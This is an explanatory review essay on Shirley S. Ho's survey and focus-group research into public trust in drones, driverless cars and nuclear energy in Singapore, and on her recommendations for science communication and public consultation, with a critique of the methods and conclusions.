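# Shirley S. Ho's recommendations for science communication and the governance of emerging technologies

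## What evidence do Ho's recommendations rest on, and why does she say that facts alone are not enough?

Shirley S. Ho is a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. She studies how the public forms opinions about new technologies, and she and her co-authors use the results to advise the people who regulate, build, explain or report on those technologies. Much of that advice starts from her survey finding that how much people know about a technology does little to predict whether they support it, once the analysis accounts for whom they trust and what benefits they expect.

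Ho earned her doctorate in mass communications at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2008. According to her biography at NTU Singapore, she is now President's Chair Professor in Communication Studies at the university and its associate vice president for humanities, social sciences and research communication. She has studied nuclear and renewable energy, driverless vehicles, drones, cultured meat, plant-based protein and food made with nanotechnology. She also advises Singapore's government, though her standing roles are mostly outside technology policy. She is vice chairman of a committee on English-language programmes at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, sits on the ministry's films committee, and served on the National Crime Prevention Council until 2023. Her funders include the National Research Foundation and the ministries of health and education.

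### Two models of how people judge a technology

Ho's surveys usually compare two models. In the knowledge deficit model, people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it, so more information should raise support. In the cognitive miser model, people save mental effort by relying on heuristic cues, or easily available signals such as trust in a source or a sense of benefit. For example, a cognitive miser asked about parcel delivery by drone would consider whether the people behind it seem reliable and whether it would be useful, rather than look into how the drone navigates and who pays if it crashes.

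A ministry planning a campaign has to choose which of these two models to rely on. If the deficit model is right, it should spend its money on explaining the technology through leaflets, exhibitions and lessons. If people are cognitive misers, the same leaflets will change few minds, and the ministry should focus more on who delivers the message and whether people can see how the technology is useful.

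Since 2008, Ho has studied whether public attitudes toward new technologies depend more on knowledge or on mental shortcuts, beginning with embryonic stem cells and moving on to nanotechnology, nuclear energy, driverless cars and fish feed. The results have usually favored the cognitive miser model, which holds that people rely on shortcuts. Cheung and Ho (2026) returned to the question in *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence* because several recent studies had linked knowledge of AI to acceptance of it. They also reasoned that people take an active part in using AI, almost as they would with a partner, so understanding how it works might matter more than it does for nuclear energy or fish feed.

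### The delivery-drone survey

Ho and Justin Cheung, a doctoral student at NTU, commissioned an online survey in English, which ran from 28 April to 17 May 2023. The 1,002 respondents were citizens or permanent residents of Singapore aged 21 or over. Quotas matched the sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education, and 54% of respondents held a university degree. Before answering, each respondent had to spend at least 30 seconds on a page that defined autonomous delivery drones. The survey measured support as agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with developing the drones in Singapore, deploying them there and government funding for the research. The average was 3.65, which indicates mild support.

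To measure knowledge, Cheung and Ho wrote ten true-or-false statements with the help of drone engineers. Some were easy to guess, such as the true statement that the drones often carry a camera. Others would have been hard for most people, such as those on whether most of the information processing happens on board, or whether Singaporean law makes clear who is responsible after an accident. The average score was 3.66 out of 10. Blind guessing would have averaged about 5, but the instructions told respondents not to guess, and "not sure" counted as wrong.

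A regression estimates how support differs with one factor while the other factors stay fixed. Cheung and Ho added their factors in an assumed causal order, starting with background and disposition, then news and knowledge, and finally opinions about sources and about the drones themselves. The coefficient β gives the size of each link in standard deviations.

| Factor, in order of entry | Variance added at that step | β in the final model | Relative weight |
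|---|---|---|---|
| Seven controls, such as age, gender and education | 3.8% | none significant | 1.6% |
| General readiness to trust AI | 19.3% | .11 | 5.5% |
| Attention to news about the drones | 7.1% | .11 | 4.9% |
| Knowledge | 0.8% | .02 (not significant) | 1.3% |
| Credibility of scientists | 16.8% for all three sources | .21 | 10.8% |
| Credibility of authorities | (same step) | .24 | 11.8% |
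| Credibility of business leaders | (same step) | −.05 (not significant) | 3.5% |
| Perceived risk | 4.5% for risk and benefit | −.09 | 0.5% |
| Perceived benefit | (same step) | .29 | 12.4% |

Knowledge had a small but significant link with support (β = .10) when Cheung and Ho added it at the fourth step. The link shrank to .04 after they added the credibility of sources and to .02 in the final model, which is too close to zero to tell from chance. If two respondents were alike on everything else in the table, the one with two more correct answers would score less than 0.02 of a point higher on the five-point scale.

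The variance a factor adds when it enters the model depends on the order of entry, because earlier factors already account for any variance they share with it. Relative weights divide up all the explained variance, including the shared parts, so the order no longer matters. Together the factors explained 52.2% of the variance in support, and the weights add up to that figure. Perceived benefit, the authorities' credibility and the scientists' credibility account for about 35 of the 52 percentage points. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking among these three is uncertain, but all three have much larger weights than knowledge.

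In their discussion, Cheung and Ho mistakenly credit the gain of 16.8 points to perceptions of risk and benefit. Their regression table shows that gain at the step for source credibility, and only 4.5 points for risk and benefit. Perceived benefit is still important. It has the largest relative weight, and it entered the regression last, after credibility had already accounted for most of what the two share.

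The .02 is arguably weaker evidence against the deficit model than it seems, because of what the final model holds constant.

The .02 is the estimate for knowledge among people who trust the same sources and see the same benefits. If learning about drones is part of what leads people to trust scientists or to see a use for the machines, then holding trust and perceived benefit fixed hides the effect of learning. Cheung and Ho place knowledge before credibility and benefit in their causal order, so the better estimate of its overall effect is the .10 from the fourth step, which is small but not nothing. The test was hard, which may have lowered even that figure. Most respondents got between one and six answers right, and Cheung and Ho concede that such bunching near the bottom of the scale can mask a real relationship.

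The distinction between knowledge and cues is also unclear. Two of the five statements used to measure perceived benefit were that drones may shorten delivery times and that they may use less energy than conventional delivery. These are beliefs about facts, which a leaflet could address. The result is therefore weaker evidence against relying on information in general than against relying on the kind of information in the quiz.

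Cheung and Ho then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through other variables. Respondents who knew more tended to find scientists and authorities more credible and to see more benefit, and people with those views tended to support the drones. Respondents who knew more also saw slightly more risk, which was linked to slightly less support. Together, these paths account for an increase of roughly 0.07 of a point in support for each extra correct answer, and no significant direct link remained. Cheung and Ho conclude that the two models may both be true to some extent.

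But because the answers were all collected at one time, the mediation analysis cannot show what came first. People who already like drones may read up on them and think well of the experts who build them. Attention to news could also explain the whole pattern, since people who follow drone news know more about drones and support them more. Cheung and Ho did not control for news attention or general readiness to trust AI in this analysis.

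Cheung and Ho still recommend teaching people about the drones, alongside work on the credibility of sources. They give two reasons: knowledge is indirectly linked to support, and acceptance without understanding or reasoned decision "may pose ethical challenges". Teaching raises support only if knowledge causes the trust and the sense of benefit that go with it, and the survey cannot establish that. The ethical reason does not depend on such a finding, and it would stand even if better-informed people turned against the drones. Cheung and Ho do not separate the two reasons when they recommend knowledge as a help "in securing support".

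### Does knowledge predict support elsewhere?

An earlier survey on driverless cars had much the same result. Ho, Leow and Leung questioned 1,006 adult Singaporeans for *Driving without the brain?* (2020). Ho reports in *Two new articles in Transportation Res. & Asian Journal of Comm!* that neither of two types of science knowledge was significantly linked to willingness to use the cars. Tech Xplore's *Safety concerns determine level of public support for driverless vehicles, finds study* (2021) identifies the two types as general science knowledge and knowledge of driverless vehicles. Affect, the feelings that the cars aroused, was strongly linked to willingness, partly because people with warmer feelings also saw more benefits. Ho and her co-authors count affect among the value predispositions, the lasting outlooks through which people interpret new information. In *What shapes our views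 of self-driving vehicles*, Ho describes respondents as only somewhat inclined to use the cars and as rating the risks above the benefits.

Ho, Xiong and Chuah surveyed 1,000 adults door to door about a possible nuclear research reactor for medical purposes in Singapore. Cheung and Ho cite this study as a case where objective knowledge of the technology did predict support while attention to news did not, though they add that such effects are typically small. In *New articles in IJPOR & Energy Policy!* (2021), Ho instead emphasizes that people relied mainly on religiosity, perceived benefit and trust in the relevant authorities as cues. These cues also altered the link between support and contextual knowledge (knowledge of how a technology applies in a given situation), so people who learn the same fact about a reactor can draw different conclusions depending on their prior beliefs.

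That is a separate reason to doubt that facts are enough. In the drone survey, knowledge had almost no link with support once the cues were taken into account. In the reactor survey, knowledge was linked with support, but the strength of the link depended on the cues. Ho and Chuah report a similar filtering effect for nuclear power in five Southeast Asian countries in *Why support nuclear energy* (2021). Ho and her colleagues also report one in *Feed for Thought*, on alternative feed for farmed fish, where cues again outweighed knowledge.

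Cheung and Ho guess that the technologies differ because people may rely on cues such as news stories when a threat feels close, as with drones or driverless cars, but reason from what they know when it feels distant. Fish feed fits neither case, perhaps because few people feel that it concerns them. The guess is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of studies that used different knowledge tests, and a harder test alone could make knowledge look irrelevant.

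The most direct challenge to Ho's claim that facts alone are not enough comes from China, in *Knowledge as a key determinant of public support for autonomous vehicles* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which reports five studies with 4,112 people in all. In one, 1,037 people answered 15 true-or-false questions about science, and those with higher scores were more supportive of autonomous vehicles (AVs) (β = .11). In another, 915 people answered ten questions about AVs themselves, with a similar result (β = .10). Each score explained only about 1% of the variance in support. How much people *thought* they knew explained more, between 5% and 10% in the same two studies. In a further study, 995 people imagined particular situations. Those with more objective knowledge were more supportive of AVs on the open road, but not of riding in one or having family and friends do so.

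Tan and colleagues also tried to change what people knew by having 808 people read three short texts about AVs, then asked them three questions about the texts. Support increased more among those who answered more questions correctly (β = .10). This comes closer to testing the deficit model than the Singapore surveys do, but everyone read the texts, so there was no comparison group, and careful readers may differ from careless ones in other ways. Support rose among 45.5% of the readers and fell among 34.7%, so a ministry that handed out the same texts should expect some people to become less supportive.

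The Chinese and Singaporean findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Cheung and Ho's survey, knowledge and support had a correlation of .25 before other factors were included, which amounts to about 6% of the variance. That raw link is stronger than the one Tan and colleagues found. But Cheung and Ho also tested knowledge alongside trust in sources and perceived benefit, which Tan and colleagues did not do. Both sets of results are consistent with informed people being somewhat more supportive and with knowledge alone being a weak predictor of anyone's opinion.

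### Six papers from two samples

Neither the drone survey nor the driverless-car survey followed people over time, so neither can show that a change in knowledge, trust or perceived benefit would change support. Cheung and Ho acknowledge this and decline to make causal claims. They also note that an online survey misses older people who are uncomfortable with technology.

There are also fewer surveys than papers. Another part of the 2023 drone survey, on drones that carry passengers, supplied three more publications. Ho announced one, on trust in AI and in its engineers, in *New article in Technology in Society (with Cheung)*. *Explainable AI and trust* (Cheung and Ho, 2025) examines how far people feel they can understand an AI system's decisions. NTU Singapore's *Trust in engineers’ skills drives use of unmanned ‘flying cars’* (2026) describes the third, also from 2025. The 2018 driverless-car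 sample was also used twice. Tech Xplore reports that Ho used the same 1,006 people for an experiment on the framing of driverless cars, published in 2021.

Six papers therefore draw on two groups of people. If one group is unusual, for instance because it contains so many graduates, every paper based on it has the same problem, and agreement among those papers is not independent confirmation. The agreement between the driverless-car and delivery-drone surveys is stronger evidence, because Ho and her co-authors ran them five years apart, with separate samples and about different machines.

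## How does she think trust in AI should be built?

In Ho's surveys, people's trust in those who supply information predicts their support for a technology better than their knowledge does, so anyone who wants that support needs to know what the trust depends on. Ho leads a research project on this question, AI Singapore's ATTAIN*SG ("Achieving Public Trust in AI in Autonomous Vehicles in Singapore"), with colleagues who include engineers and a legal scholar. The project's stated benefit is that the authorities can learn how much people trust the governance of AI in vehicles, then change policy "to achieve higher acceptance based on stronger public trust".

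That goal concerns people's trust, which is different from trustworthiness, the qualities that give people reason to trust. A company can gain trust through good publicity without making its cars any safer, or fail to gain it even though its cars are safe. Some of Ho's advice would make an AI system or an organisation more trustworthy, and some would only make people trust it more.

### What people want from the AI and its makers

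In *Trustworthiness of Policymakers, Technology Developers, and Media Organizations Involved in Introducing AI*, Goh and Ho (2024) start from a standard model in which trust in an organisation rests on its ability, benevolence and integrity. Tong Jee Goh, a research fellow at NTU, and Ho held six focus groups in Singapore to find out what else people would look for in the organisations that introduce AVs. They recruited the 56 participants, aged 21 to 77, through posters on social media. Drivers and non-drivers met separately because earlier studies had found that the two groups see AVs differently.

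*Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles*, by Ho and Goh, also reports the qualities the public wanted in the AI itself, along with the views of nine academics and industry developers. The table shows the conduct each quality requires.

| Quality | Expected of | Conduct it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | AI | Carry out driving tasks accurately, and call for medical help in an emergency |
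| Reliability | AI | Perform the same tasks consistently |
| Helpfulness | AI | Assist after an accident, for example by producing a report that helps settle who is liable |
| Controllability | AI | Let a person take part in the decision when an accident is imminent |
| Explainability | AI | Show how it reached a decision |
| Ability | All three kinds of organisation | Regulators understand how the AI works, developers can adapt it to vehicles, and the media can produce varied content about it |
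| Benevolence | All three | Act in the interest of the people they serve |
| Integrity | All three | Regulators set sound rules, developers keep to accepted principles, and the media report objectively and from evidence |
| Public communication | Policymakers and developers | Report progress on policy and research, and gather feedback on how usable the product is |
| Collaboration | Policymakers and developers | Work with other organisations to improve their own operations |
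| Acclaim | Organisations, above all developers | Build a strong track record that people know about |
| Affiliation | Media | Form professional ties with the main organisations in the field |

Most of these practices would be worthwhile even if they changed nobody's opinion. A car that calls an ambulance helps the injured passenger whatever the passenger thinks of AI, and a regulator who understands the software is more likely to notice a fault in it. An outsider could also check whether an organisation had followed them.

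Acclaim is a less reliable guide. The developers in the study said firms made popular by their track records have an edge in gaining trust, and the public agreed. A record of safe driving is good evidence, but the popularity it brings is not, and could put a newcomer with a safer system at a disadvantage. Affiliation could even work against integrity. Participants thought ties with the main organisations would make reporting more rigorous, and access to engineers could help a journalist avoid mistakes. But a newsroom that depends on a developer for access also has a reason to criticise it less.

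One developer expected the public to trust an AI that drives a car as a careful person would, braking gradually, and to lose trust in one that brakes hard or changes lanes abruptly, although the AI can easily do both. But braking hard is sometimes the safest thing to do, so an engineer who tuned the car to seem trustworthy might make it less safe.

The focus groups are a good way to discover which qualities people have in mind, but they cannot show how common each view is or whether an organisation that adopted those qualities would gain any trust. Developers may also be poor judges of what needs explaining. In *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, Ho and Goh (2025) used seven focus groups to compare how drivers, non-drivers and developers picture AI in vehicles. All three saw benefits in autonomous vehicle transport services, but they pictured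 the technological and social risks differently, so a developer who addresses only developers' concerns will miss some of the public's.

### Trust in the system and trust in its engineers

In its part on passenger drones (unpiloted air taxis), the 2023 drone survey measured trust in the AI system separately from trust in the people who build it. In *Trust in artificial intelligence, trust in engineers, and news media*, Ho and Cheung (2024) added both kinds of trust to a standard model of why consumers adopt a technology.

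Respondents who trusted the AI system were more willing to use a passenger drone, partly because they had a more favourable attitude to the drones and partly for other reasons. Trust in the engineers predicted willingness only through attitude. Ho and Cheung conclude that the two kinds of trust can be seen as separate. Attention to news predicted both kinds of trust to a similar degree, so the study found no evidence that news coverage builds one without the other.

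Separate kinds of trust can still be related. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes research in twelve countries by Cvetkovic and colleagues (2026), who found a close relationship between trust in AI and trust in the companies that develop and deploy it. A company also includes more than its engineers, so someone could admire the people who write the software and still doubt the executives who decide when to launch it.

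Cheung and Ho examined trust in the engineers more closely in a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*. According to NTU Singapore, the survey measured trust in the engineers' technical ability, concern for public welfare and ethics. Only trust in their technical ability was linked to favourable views of the drones and willingness to use them.

The other 2025 paper, on explainability, has a similar result for trust in the AI itself. In a blog post about it, Cheung and Ho define three kinds of trust: trust in performance (how well the AI operates), in purpose (how well its objectives match people's own goals), and in process (whether it makes decisions appropriately). In their structural equation model, which estimates a chain of links at once, people who paid more attention to news about AI felt more able to understand AI, and people who felt this had more trust of all three kinds. But Cheung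 and Ho report that only trust in performance was relevant to support for the drones.

It would be a mistake for a developer to take these two papers as permission to show off its engineering and neglect ethics. One reason is that when several kinds of trust overlap, a statistical model that includes them all may attribute the shared effect to the strongest one and none of it to the rest. Another is that both papers measure support for a passenger drone or willingness to use one, and a person deciding whether to board an aircraft with no pilot will naturally think first about whether it will crash. The results might be different if the question were who should pay after an accident, or who may keep the passenger's travel records.

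Some evidence suggests that people who support AI also want it controlled. Cayabyab and Trajano (2026), in *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore*, surveyed 1,014 adults in May 2024 for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). People who scored higher on a scale of everyday ethical awareness were more supportive of AI research, use and regulation, and the link was strongest for regulation. The scale measures people's own ethics, not their trust in other people's, so the finding does not contradict Cheung and Ho. It suggests that a survey that measures only support for AI will miss part of what people want. SUTD's *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point* likewise argues that trust goes beyond safety and reliability, and cites images of a burning Waymo robotaxi as a symbol of wider anxiety about technology and social change.

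### The case for explaining algorithms

Ho and Cheung want the public to be told how an AI system makes its decisions. They reason that explanations help people understand the AI's behaviour, which raises trust, and that trust leads to acceptance. They think explanations are especially important for risky uses such as passenger drones, where they could ease unwarranted concerns. Explanation can also start before people have any contact with the system. NTU's *New pub on Perceptions of AI-powered drones in PUS (with Cheung)* defines perceived explainability as an impression that people form at that stage, and the survey suggests that they get it partly from the news.

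In their post, Cheung and Ho observe that many jurisdictions do not legally require AI systems to be explainable, so the task "falls largely on science and technology communicators". This is fair, but communicators can fill only part of the gap. A journalist or press officer can explain only what the developer discloses, and a developer with no duty to disclose may withhold the cases where the system fails. Cheung and Ho do not ask for such a duty in the post. Without one, their advice depends on voluntary disclosure by the companies whose systems most need explaining.

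Neither 2025 paper shows that an explanation would have the hoped-for effect. NTU Singapore writes that people come to trust the engineers "when the algorithms enabling the aerial taxis are explained to them", but it describes a survey and doesn't mention comparing people who received an explanation with people who did not. People who already trust engineers may simply be more inclined to feel that the technology makes sense.

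That feeling of being informed is also different from understanding. The same respondents scored low on the delivery-drone quiz. Those who paid more attention to news about delivery drones did somewhat better, with a correlation of .33, so people may learn something from the news. But attention to the news accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. A person could follow the coverage and feel well informed without knowing what the drone does when it loses its signal.

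If explanations do raise trust, they could raise it too far. *Describe or Direct*, a paper on AI explanations in a medical imaging rostering task, cites research in which explanations increased trust, reduced it or encouraged critical thinking, and warns that excessive trust can lead people to accept a machine's errors. In an AV that still needs human backup, a driver with too much trust could stop watching the road. A good explanation would tell that driver when not to rely on the AI, and so might lower trust in some situations.

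Lay people may not want much detail either. *From Black Box to Transparency*, on autonomous driving, cites studies in which short, task-relevant explanations helped more than complex ones, which could erode trust. Some of the researchers it cites think people can trust a system based on safety assurances without understanding how it works, while others consider explainability essential where safety is at stake. Cheung and Ho's finding on performance gives the first group some support. If people mainly want to know that the drone works, published test results and accident rates might reassure them more directly than an account of the algorithm, though their survey did not compare the two.

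Cheung and Ho acknowledge that they do not yet know how best to explain an algorithm. They propose experiments that compare text with audio, short explanations with detailed ones, and accounts of what the AI did with accounts of how or why it did it. These experiments would be more useful if they also included a group that received no explanation and an AI system with known faults. Researchers could then see whether a good explanation raises trust in a reliable system and lowers it in a faulty one.

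They would also need to measure more than stated trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how the design of AI systems affects trust. Of these, 24 relied only on self-reports, and 12 did not define trust. What people say about trusting a vehicle may not match what they do when it prompts them to take over.

### Whose word to rely on

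Ho's advice on information sources comes mainly from the delivery-drone survey, where the credibility of scientists and authorities, but not of business leaders, predicted support. Cheung and Ho conclude that it is essential for the public to trust those who supply information about AI. They suspect that people discount business leaders because they expect commercial interests to come first.

The contrast between business leaders and the other sources is weaker than it looks. Respondents rated their trust in business leaders' information at 3.24 on average, above the midpoint of the five-point scale, compared with 3.56 for scientists and 3.69 for authorities. Trust in business leaders also had a correlation of .42 with support. This link disappeared only when Cheung and Ho accounted for trust in the other sources, because people who trusted business leaders mostly trusted scientists too.

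Cheung and Ho measured trust in "scientists" by averaging trust in university researchers with trust in engineers and programmers who work for drone companies. A ministry therefore cannot use the survey to decide whether to invite a professor or a company engineer to speak. At most, the survey suggests that a technical expert may be more persuasive than an executive, which fits the finding that trust in engineers' ability matters most.

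Cheung and Ho warn that although favourable framing in the news can influence acceptance, it will probably undermine people's confidence in the source and do harm in the long run if they see it as manipulative. This is good advice, but it doesn't address manipulation that people fail to notice.

In the same discussion, they suggest a tactic that is hard to reconcile with the warning. If information must come from a commercial source, naming the source later may counteract some of the harm from low credibility and allow "a more objective reception of the information". They base this on a meta-analysis of persuasion research. The tactic has some merit when readers can judge a claim for themselves, such as an argument about whether drones would reduce traffic, because knowing the speaker in advance might make them dismiss a sound argument.

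Most people cannot check a company's statement that its drone is safe, however, so the source is part of their evidence. The delay withholds it while they are forming a view. People who learn afterwards that they were reading a manufacturer's message may well feel manipulated. Cheung and Ho themselves cite transparency among the qualities the public expects of AI developers. A company that wants to be trustworthy would do better to name itself at the start and give people a way to check the claim, such as an independent test.

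### Would the advice work where people distrust the government?

Official sources are unusually easy to recommend in Singapore because people there tend to trust the government. ETHOS's *More than a Feeling* (2025) puts trust in Singapore's government at 77% in 2024, compared with 50% for governments worldwide in 2023. Confidence in the government on AI is lower but still substantial. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Singaporeans had high or complete confidence in the government to develop, use and govern AI.

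Cheung and Ho doubt that their results would hold in places without high institutional trust or regulated news media. If people do not see the authorities as trustworthy stewards of AI, Cheung and Ho would not expect trust in those authorities to predict support for AI as well as it does in Singapore. They may be right, but low trust does not necessarily weaken the link between trust and support. In a country where most people distrust the government, the few who trust it could still be much more supportive of AI than everyone else. The practical advice would still fail, because most people who heard a minister endorse AI would not believe the endorsement.

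News coverage poses a similar problem. Cheung and Ho examined 39 articles about delivery drones from two Singaporean newspapers and a government news service, and found the tone mostly neutral or positive. They acknowledge that attention to news may be linked to support only where coverage has that tone. Where newspapers report many crashes, people who follow the news closely might trust AI less, and their lower trust might be justified.

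Even within Singapore, it is unclear which authorities the advice refers to. Cheung and Ho averaged trust in the Singaporean government with trust in international institutions, giving a United Nations aviation agency and an airline association as examples of the latter. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) reports a national online survey in which people trusted Singapore's government, universities and military to oversee AI, but had little confidence in international organisations. The report recommends that trusted national institutions shape and carry out AI governance.

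The two surveys asked about different things. A person might believe an aviation agency's facts about drones without wanting an international body to govern AI. In Cheung and Ho's data, people who scored high on one half of the trust measure also tended to score high on the other. But the measure averages the two halves, so it cannot show which one accounts for the link with support, and a ministry should not assume that an international endorsement would help as much as its own.

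Unlike the drone surveys, the newer study *From Social Trust to AI Technology Acceptance* followed people over time, surveying 650 people in Singapore twice about AVs. AcademicJobs describes the study in *Panel Study Illuminates Pathways from Social Trust to AI Acceptance* but does not name the researchers, so Ho's involvement is unconfirmed. It reports that attention to news predicted trust in developers, regulators and the media. This trust predicted trust in the technology and a stronger sense of its benefits, which played the central part in acceptance.

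Surveying people twice lets researchers test whether trust in the first survey predicts a later change in acceptance. They also need to test whether people who already accept AVs become more trusting, and AcademicJobs mentions no such test. The proposed chain runs from news to trust in organisations, then to trust in the technology and perceived benefits, and finally to acceptance. With only two surveys, researchers cannot measure each step at a separate time. Something else that changed between the surveys, such as a well-publicised trial without accidents, could also have raised both trust and acceptance.

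## When should the public be engaged, and who should do it?

Ho wants the public involved before a company explains its algorithm or publishes its accident rate. By then, the company has usually decided how the machine will behave. In remarks published by Tech Xplore in 2021, she said public consultation is still necessary even after all the safety measures are in place. She wanted the public's concerns, "especially those of a moral and ethical nature", to inform the development of driverless cars before their large-scale launch.

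Public engagement can mean anything from a one-way explanation to a consultation that can change a decision, and Ho is calling for consultation here. Moral concerns are a good reason to consult the public, because technical expertise doesn't settle them. Engineers can measure how fast a car stops on a wet road, but they have no special authority on how much risk it should impose on its passenger to spare a pedestrian.

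Ho's advice on timing is somewhat open to interpretation. During development, an objection can still change the design, but people have to imagine a vehicle they have never seen. Once the safety measures are in place, people can judge a real vehicle, but the designers have few choices left. Consultation at that stage matters only if it can still alter or delay the launch.

### The framing experiment

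Ho gave this advice while announcing an experiment on framing, which means presenting an issue so that one aspect stands out. Her team chose three frames (safety, jobs and the economy, and data collection) from an analysis of *Straits Times* reports published between 2015 and 2020. The participants were the 1,006 people from the 2018 driverless-car survey, so either the team went back to them later or Tech Xplore got a date wrong.

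The participants read positive and negative blog posts about driverless cars, then rated the cars on five scales (bad to good, foolish to wise, unpleasant to pleasant, useless to useful, and dangerous to safe) and said how much they supported them. Ho reports in her summary that complementary frames, which point the same way, produced stronger attitudes and support, while contradictory frames produced more neutral views. She had earlier studied the same contrast for green energy in *Complementary versus competitive framing effects in the context of pro-environmental attitudes* (Detenber, Ho and colleagues, 2019).

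When people read contradictory posts, however, the negative post outweighed the positive one. People who read about the dangers of driverless cars had less favourable attitudes even when they also read that the cars could create many high-paying jobs. The same happened when the positive post was about data and described a car that makes life easier by remembering its owner's schedule.

Ho suggests that people may be reacting to AI's limited ability to make judgements involving human values, particularly when an accident is unavoidable. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that most people care more about a serious injury than about a convenient car or someone else's new job. The attitude measure also favoured the safety posts, because one of its five scales directly measured whether people thought the cars were dangerous or safe.

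It is also hard to separate the effect of the subject from that of the negative tone, since a negative post on safety differs from a positive post on jobs in both respects. But Ho reports that safety messages had a stronger effect than economic ones, which suggests that the subject mattered.

The experiment is a good reason to address safety when talking to the public. It did not test consultation, because participants had no say in any decision. Support responded to what people read about safety, and a frightening post could lower support for a safe car, so Tech Xplore's claim that support "hinges on how safe they are" does not follow from the experiment.

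### Small pieces of information, supplied continuously

Ho also writes that framing effects on attitudes do not last and that new information easily challenges them. She therefore advises communicators to stop concentrating on being first and to keep giving the public small pieces of new information. She expects this to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a new belief contradicts an old one.

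If framing effects are so short-lived, it makes sense to keep communicating. A ministry that spends its whole communication budget on the launch will have nothing left when the first accident is in the news. The claim about giving information in small pieces is more speculative. To test it, researchers would have to compare a group given the information gradually with a group given the same information all at once, and neither Ho nor Tech Xplore describes such a comparison.

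This advice is compatible with early consultation, because a consultation does not need a finished message. A transport ministry could ask residents during the design stage what would worry them about a driverless shuttle, then report every few weeks what the trials had found and what it had changed in response. Residents would come to the next meeting better informed. But the updates would have to include bad news, or they would only promote the shuttle.

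### Nuclear energy in Singapore

Singapore has not decided whether to use nuclear energy, so early consultation is still possible there. NTU Singapore's *Public support for nuclear energy in Southeast Asia generally low* reports that 22% of respondents in Singapore favoured developing nuclear energy and more than half opposed it. The surveys were conducted door-to-door with 1,000 people in each of five countries.

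Figures like these give little idea of what would change an opponent's mind. Focus groups can reveal more. For *I can live with nuclear energy if…*, Ho, Looi and colleagues (2018) held four with Singaporeans aged 18 to 69. The title expresses conditional acceptance, which people can't express when asked only whether they are for or against nuclear energy. For example, someone who would accept a reactor only if its inspectors were independent wants a rule requiring that independence, so a leaflet won't satisfy them.

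Millennials, Generation X and baby boomers largely agreed on the risks and costs of nuclear energy and on whether to support it. They differed on its benefits and on which sources of information were credible. The abstract by Ho, Looi and colleagues lists trust in the organisations that might be involved as both an agreement and a difference, so a ministry should be careful about using it to choose one spokesperson for every age group.

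Seven years later, on 6 November 2025, opposition MP Pritam Singh asked in Parliament what the government's public education on nuclear energy would cover, and mentioned a 2018 paper on public perception supported by the National Research Foundation. This is probably the focus-group paper, since the year and subject match and the foundation is one of Ho's funders. But the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQ on public education plans for Singapore’s assessment* (2025) does not name the paper's authors, so the link to Ho is unconfirmed.

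Tan See Leng, the minister responsible for energy, replied that public education would cover both benefits and risks. He wanted the public to understand that newer reactors are safer, that nuclear energy could improve energy security and reduce emissions, and that Singapore is building the expertise to make a considered decision. In all of this, the government informs the public, much as in the knowledge deficit model. The reply does not mention consultation, but Singh had asked only about education, so the omission does not rule it out.

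*Nuclear power* (2026), a white paper from the Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk (IPUR) at the National University of Singapore, goes further. It recommends dialogue in which officials listen, and advises against limiting engagement to key decision points and topics chosen in advance. One reason it gives is that, in research on nuclear waste sites, opposition tends to rise significantly when people feel that the authorities have imposed a decision without adequate consultation.

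The white paper also points out that people generally do not distinguish between older and newer reactors and that they judge new proposals by past accidents, which makes the minister's message harder to convey. IPUR thinks explaining the difference may help. Tan was still making the case a year after his reply. According to AsiaOne's *'No option off the table'* (2026), he said that the chance of a meltdown with one newer fuel was very low but he could not say it was zero. Admitting the remaining risk is better than promising perfect safety, but it still treats the public as an audience.

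There is some evidence that support can grow without much consultation. IPUR reports that 29% of people in France favoured building nuclear plants in 2020 and 45% opposed it. By 2024, after the government had announced a large investment programme, 48% were in favour and 25% against. The announcement may not have caused the change, since Europe also had a gas crisis in those years. Even so, a government that cares only about support could conclude that it should decide first and let opinion follow. The better argument for consulting early is that people who will live with a reactor and its waste should have some influence over whether and how the government builds it.

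Singapore has time to engage the public on nuclear energy, because experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency won't begin reviewing until 2027 whether the country has the expertise and institutions to make an informed decision. In CNA's *Singapore approaching nuclear energy with 'open mind' but mindful of constraints* (2026), the environment minister, Grace Fu, includes public confidence among the considerations for any decision. Online comments are a poor measure of that confidence, because people with strong feelings write most of them. AcademicJobs' *NTU Researchers Shed Light on Singaporeans' Nuclear Energy Anxieties* describes a newer study of such comments, by Goh and Ho, as showing widespread apprehension.

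### Are scientists willing to do it?

Scientists are obvious candidates for this work, since the public tends to believe them. Ho, Goh and Chuah (2022), in *Perceived behavioral control as a moderator*, asked what makes scientists willing to engage the public. In July and August 2018 they invited 2,662 researchers at Singapore's public universities and research institutes to take an online survey, and 706 (about 27%) completed it. They report a higher response rate, 40.9%, because their formula allows for invitees who may not have been eligible.

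The table gives the main results of their regression.

| What the scientist reported | β |
|---|---|
| Seeing communication with the public as good and enjoyable | .34 |
| Feeling a personal obligation to take part | .29 |
| Confidence in explaining science to non-experts | .19 |
| Believing that colleagues and superiors take part | .00 (not significant) |
| Believing that media appearances help a career | .01 (not significant) |
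| Giving weight to possible criticism from peers or supervisors | .04 (not significant) |

Ho and colleagues conclude that scientists may see engagement more as a moral duty than as a way to advance their careers. Institutions still matter, however. An earlier qualitative study by Ho, Looi and Goh (2020) found that scientists in Singapore felt they lacked time, skills and organisational support. Their employers put research output first and gave engagement little credit in work evaluations.

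The two findings are compatible because scientists may be willing in principle to meet residents but spend the time on other work, such as grant applications. Scientists who volunteer for a survey about engagement are also likely to be keener on it than others, as the authors acknowledge, and some may have exaggerated their willingness in order to look good.

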